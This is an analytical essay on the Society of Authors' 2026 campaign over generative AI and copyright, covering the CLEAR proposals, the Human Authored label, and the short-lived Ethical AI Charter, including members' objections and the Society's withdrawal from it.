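On 29 January 2026 the Society and four other bodies, representing illustrators, musicians, photographers and performers, launched the report *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*. It draws on surveys of about 10,000 creators, though most of its figures for authors were not new. In its most striking example, the illustrator Chris Haughton got the image generator Midjourney to draw a squirrel in his style. The cover of his picture book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one dataset.

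According to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, 99% of the creators surveyed said that companies had scraped their work without consent. Many of them must have been guessing, since 77% of the 13,574 writers in the earlier survey did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. Another of the campaign's statistics is impossible as stated. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) reported that photographers' income was down "by 142%" in a year. Their average reported loss had risen from about £14,400 to £35,000, an increase of roughly 142%, so the figure seems to be the rise in losses misreported as a fall in income.

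The report's proposals go by the name CLEAR:

- **Consent:** developers must ask before they train on a work.
- **Licensing:** each creative sector gets a licensing model that suits it.
- **Ethical use:** training data must come from lawfully licensed works.
- **Accountability:** developers disclose their data and give creators simple tools to check it.
- **Remuneration:** creators are paid.

In its posts about CLEAR, the Society of Authors went further than Ganley had in the Lords. It asked the government to "clarify" the 1988 Act and to support a "statutory licensing scheme". Clarifying an Act means amending it or adding to it, which is hard to reconcile with Ganley's claim that copyright law needed no changes. The phrase "statutory licensing scheme" was risky because a statutory licence usually lets people use a work without asking as long as they pay a set fee, which would take away copyright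 owners' right to refuse. The Society presumably meant a voluntary scheme with legal backing, since it put consent first.

Fox O'Loughlin helped to present the report at a parliamentary roundtable on 10 February under her pen name, Sam Blake. Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World?* lists her on the panel beside the report's author, Rachel Drury. As chair of the committee that sets policy, Fox O'Loughlin had signed the campaign's main letter and spoken at its main protest, but she left most of the detailed argument to Ganley.

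In 2026 the Society also launched a Human Authored label with the US Authors Guild. Authors register their books for free and can then print the label on the back cover. Ganley said that technology companies and online retailers ought to be labelling AI-generated books, as the Australian Society of Authors reported, but the government had not made them do it. The scheme can only partly replace such labelling, because people who upload machine-written copycats will leave the label off, and readers will learn little from its absence until most human authors use it.

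On 6 March the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) published a report that set out the limitations of an opt-out and favoured a "licensing-first approach". It also considered how to ensure that licensing money reaches individual creators, a question that Ganley's examples of publishers' deals had left open. Four days later, authors protested at the London Book Fair with a book containing only their names.

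On 18 March the government gave up its preference for an exception with an opt-out. A photograph published under the headline "YES to Copyright!" in the European Writers' Council's *UK* (2026) shows Ganley waiting for the announcement outside the science department with the leaders of other creators' groups. The Society contributed to this success, but it was one of many campaigners, as it had been in 2023. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *written evidence (AIC0001)* describes an alliance of more than 70 organisations and companies, of which the Society is one.

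Ganley had kept the law as it was but had not won the regulation she wanted. Ministers did not permanently rule out an exception, and they left open whether companies must disclose their training data, whether authors will be paid for past use, and what to do about models trained abroad. The Alliance therefore started a petition for compulsory disclosure, open until 29 October 2026, and downthetubes reported in *New UK petition calls for greater transparency on AI “training data”* that the Society had joined it. By then the campaigners also had to persuade new people. The Association of Illustrators told its members in *AI and the Future of Illustration*, a call for fresh evidence, that the prime minister's resignation made this an important moment to explain to decision-makers what was happening to their work.

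## The ethical AI charter and the members' objections, October and November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 ministers had still not made AI companies disclose their training data, and the Society asked its own industry for promises instead. On 14 October it launched the Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries, a voluntary code for publishers, agents, prize bodies and other organisations that use generative AI. The Society had drawn it up with the Creators' Rights Alliance, the US Authors Guild and writers' organisations in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, according to *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026). The Society withdrew a week after the launch.

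An early list of signatories in the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) had seven names: the Society, its partners in those three countries, the publisher Alma Books, Common Field and Etched Tech. It did not include the Authors Guild or the Alliance, which Ganley chaired.

### What signatories promised

The four headline commitments are broad. Signatories would "promote responsible and ethical use" of generative AI, make sure that any AI they used was "used for good", and work "mindfully" in relation to jobs and the environment. The word "mindfully" is so vague that it is hard to see how a publisher could break that promise. Signatories would also follow best practice as it evolved, including an adapted version of the CLEAR framework from the joint report *Brave New World?* and ten principles that UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture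 agency, wrote mainly for governments.

The practical promises are firmer. A signatory would train its staff, assess the risks of each proposed use, and publish a policy explaining when it did and did not use generative AI. It would disclose when AI-generated content formed a "material part" of a book and expect authors to do the same for their manuscripts. It would favour AI services whose developers license their training data, but only "where viable alternatives exist". The Society of Authors acknowledged in the same text that developers had built most commercial language models without permission or payment, so many signatories could have kept using the models they already had.

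The clause on consent matters most to authors and illustrators, because in one respect it goes further than copyright. If a publisher has bought the copyright in an illustrator's pictures, copyright would not stop it from uploading them to an image generator to produce the sequel, but the Charter would require it to "seek consent" from the illustrator first. On a literal reading, the publisher could ask, be refused and go ahead anyway, because the clause only requires it to seek consent, and the next promise is only to avoid using work without permission from "the rightsholder", which here is the publisher itself. The clause also doesn't protect people who would have been commissioned later. If a novelist agrees to a machine translation, the translator who would have had the job has no say.

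Nobody would have checked any of this. To join, a representative filled in a web form and confirmed that they could legally act for the organisation. Signatories had no deadlines or numerical targets, such as a ceiling on machine-translated titles, and did not have to report to anyone outside. Authors had no procedure to complain about a signatory that broke its commitments or to have it struck off.

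### How the leaders and their supporters presented it

Ganley described the Charter as a response to "the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" and a small step towards defining "what ethical and responsible AI might look like". For most of the campaign the Society's leaders had talked about copyright and income, but Ganley now called AI "not only a danger to human creativity but also to broader society". Davis linked the launch to recent warnings from inside AI companies about risks to humanity.

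Those risks may be serious, but a publisher's rules about chatbots would do almost nothing to reduce them, as the Society admitted on the Charter's page. The wider warning that generative AI threatened society also fitted poorly with the code's call for organisations to promote responsible use of it.

Ganley also urged the new government to use its presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies that the UK was due to lead in 2027, to show that it was willing to regulate AI and enforce UK copyright law. Ministers can do both without the G20, which cannot make law. The presidency could be more useful for dealing with models trained abroad, which Ganley did not mention in her statement, because the country that holds it has a large say in what the other members discuss.

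Fox O'Loughlin was more enthusiastic. She said it was time for authors, publishers and the industry "to commit to ethical uses of AI", and promised to encourage all her publishers to sign. She chairs the management committee, so her support is strong evidence that the elected leadership, and not only the staff, knew about the Charter.

Two well-known novelists backed the Charter. Kazuo Ishiguro wanted "a core set of principles we can debate and continue to review", around which creative people could rally. Tracy Chevalier said the book world had "a big problem" with AI, ranging from authors who used it to write their books to publishers who issued AI-generated works with no author, and she valued the Charter as a step towards transparency. Hers is the better argument, because publishers can deliver disclosure and readers can't easily get it by other means. Her argument also supports a disclosure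 code, which would not need to call anything ethical.

### Ganley's defence

The reaction online was hostile, and on 15 October Ganley (2026) apologised in *CEO Blog*, writing of the charter that "we clearly failed to communicate its purpose". On the same day Albanese (2026), in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global 'Charter' for the 'Ethical' Use*, gave the publishing trade a fair summary of the text, reporting that signatories would pledge to use generative AI responsibly and balance its benefits against its effects on people and the planet. Members were objecting to much the same pledge, so poor communication was only part of the trouble.

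Ganley mainly argued that publishers were already using generative AI "in the shadows", where nobody could monitor it. She wanted every publisher to say publicly whether, how and where it used the technology. Authors who opposed AI could then press publishers to limit the harm. The Charter would encourage those who saw a case for using AI, as in data analysis and summarising, to do so responsibly.

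The idea is reasonable. If a publisher's policy rules out AI cover art, an agent can quote it when a suspicious cover arrives, and can ask a rival publisher why it has no policy. But the publishers with the most to hide have the least reason to sign. Those that do sign would publish general rules without having to list each use, so a firm could formally comply while its staff kept using AI without disclosing it. Ganley also gave no figures for hidden use and named no publisher, so the size of the problem is unclear.

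One of her assurances contradicted the Charter. She wrote, "We do not encourage generative AI use," but in the Charter the Society aimed "to encourage the ethical adoption of generative AI services" where a use had a clear purpose and its risks had been assessed.

### Was the Society's position "unchanged"?

Ganley also insisted that the Society's position on generative AI "remains unchanged". This was true of its demands on AI companies. It still demanded permission, payment and transparency, as its leaders had since 2023, and the Charter did not release any developer from those demands.

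Ganley's judgement of AI itself had changed. In March 2025 she had said "We are not against AI" and that many members used AI tools for prompts. The Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA) had taken a similar line in August 2024, accepting that generative AI programs "can be useful tools" if companies developed and used them legally, sustainably and ethically. But in October 2026 Ganley wrote that there could never be "any truly ethical use of generative AI", and counted herself among "those of us who vehemently oppose" its use.

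Ganley's statements could be consistent if she favours generative AI in principle but holds that every current use is tainted, because the developers trained their models on books they had not licensed. This reading fits the first reason she gave in October and the Charter, in which the Society said that "truly ethical" generative AI depended on correcting and regulating such problems. Supposing that in 2025 she meant AI in general, including older systems that sort or predict, does not reconcile the statements, because the tools that help authors with prompts are generative.

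It does not fit the word "never". A model trained entirely on licensed books would remove the objection to unlicensed training. Ganley's other reasons were damage to the environment and harm to "disempowered communities". Licences would not address either, though cleaner power and better working conditions might reduce both. The two positions conflict as written, but they would be compatible if she had written that no use was truly ethical *yet*.

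She could still say that the Society tolerates what it thinks unethical, as many organisations do, but that is quite different from being "not against" it. It is also awkward for her own members, because over a third of the translators in the Society's 2024 survey had used generative AI in their work, and by the standard of October 2026 none of them had done so in a truly ethical way. The contradiction within the leadership was sharper, since Fox O'Loughlin had asked the industry only the day before to commit to "ethical uses of AI".

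Ganley was writing to angry members a day after the launch, and may have put the point more absolutely than she would have at a calmer time. But this was the Society's official explanation of its policy, and anyone comparing it with her earlier statements would conclude that the demands were the same but the attitude had hardened.

### KJ Charles's objections

The most detailed criticism came on 16 October from the novelist KJ Charles, a member of the Society. In *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, she described "howling rage" on the social network Bluesky and published her letter to Ganley. She agreed with Ganley that generative AI could not be truly ethical, but complained that the Charter "concedes by its very existence" that it could be.

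Ganley's post did not answer this. It made the inconsistency easier to see, because she was now rejecting in her own name an idea in the Charter's title. There is a defensible view between the two. A publisher might use a chatbot to draft picture descriptions for blind readers, or an image generator to avoid paying an illustrator. Both tools may depend on the same unlicensed copying, but the second use does extra harm. One can ask publishers to avoid the second without calling the first ethical. The Society could have called its code a charter on *responsible* or *disclosed* use with little loss.

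Charles's second objection was that publishers could use the Charter to "virtue-wash" their use of AI, because they would face no inspections or consequences. She overstated this slightly when she wrote that the Charter contained no "required action", as signatories had to publish a policy and seek consent before using a creator's work to train a model. An outsider could check whether a policy existed but would find it much harder to discover whether the publisher followed it, and on that she was right. Ganley offered no answer. An obvious start would have been an annual statement of actual uses, a complaints panel and the power to expel signatories, though the Society would have had to find the staff to run them and might have attracted fewer publishers.

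Charles also thought it "jawdroppingly naive" to expect the Charter to change anyone's mind. Publishers who wanted to cut staff already knew they would be putting people out of work, Charles argued, and none would decide to retrain the copy editors it was about to sack because it had read the text. Ganley's defence is stronger against this objection, because exposing a publisher to criticism can work even if the publisher knows what it is doing. A firm that depends on authors' goodwill may hesitate to announce that it has replaced its illustrators. But this works only on firms that sign and tell the truth, so the missing checks are still a problem.

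Charles's last objection was that, as far as she could see, none of the writers' organisations had consulted its members before signing in their names. Ganley did not dispute this on 15 October. She promised to listen to feedback and to discuss the Charter at the annual general meeting on 19 November, five weeks after the Society had signed.

The management committee can set policy without a ballot, so the leaders probably broke no rule, but they had good reasons to consult members. Members had voted on AI at a general meeting in 2024, so the leaders knew how strongly many of them felt. The Charter also affected authors directly, since signatories would expect them to disclose when AI had "materially shaped" their work. A union that helps employers draw up new expectations of its own members would normally be wise to consult them first. Ganley was least able to answer the objection about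 consultation, because by then she could only consult members late.

### The survey, the withdrawal and the annual general meeting

By 19 October the Society of Authors was using its online *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) to ask members whether they saw any value, in principle, in a charter that "encourages accountability around AI use", and what they would change. The Society suggested two possible changes: dropping the word "ethical" from the title and replacing the word "promote".

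These suggestions addressed the core of Charles's first objection, but they would not have addressed her second. The Society was making them within a week of the launch. Members could propose checks or penalties in the comments, but the examples included neither. Someone who wanted publishers to be accountable could also answer yes to the main question and still think that this Charter made them accountable for very little, so a large majority in favour would not have been an endorsement of the Charter.

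On 21 October the Society withdrew from the Charter "to allow time to listen to members' views and concerns". It planned to discuss the next steps at its annual general meeting, according to the notice by Davis, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026). The Bookseller gave the cause in its headline, *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026). Davis did not say whether the Charter had been a mistake. Ganley spoke of a pause and said that she would take members' views back to the partner organisations, according to *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. The Society may therefore have meant to return to a revised version.

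It is hard to tell how many members wanted the Society to withdraw. It gave no count of the complaints, and furious people are more likely to post on Bluesky than people mildly in favour. Most writers in the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society's earlier survey would have welcomed a collective licence for AI use, and presumably not all of them believe that generative AI can never be used ethically. The backlash was strong enough to reverse the leaders' decision in a week, but it does not show that most members shared Charles's view.

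The annual general meeting could have settled the question, since members can direct the committee. No public report of the meeting's decision is readily available, nor is any announcement from the partner organisations about whether they are keeping the Charter. One report suggests that the Charter outlasted the Society's departure. On 23 October Sutton (2026), in *Des auteurs s'unissent dans le monde pour lancer une charte éthique*, reported for a French book site that 22 organisations around the world had signed a new ethical charter on AI. The date and description suggest that this was the same Charter, in which case it had about three times as many signatories as on the early list.
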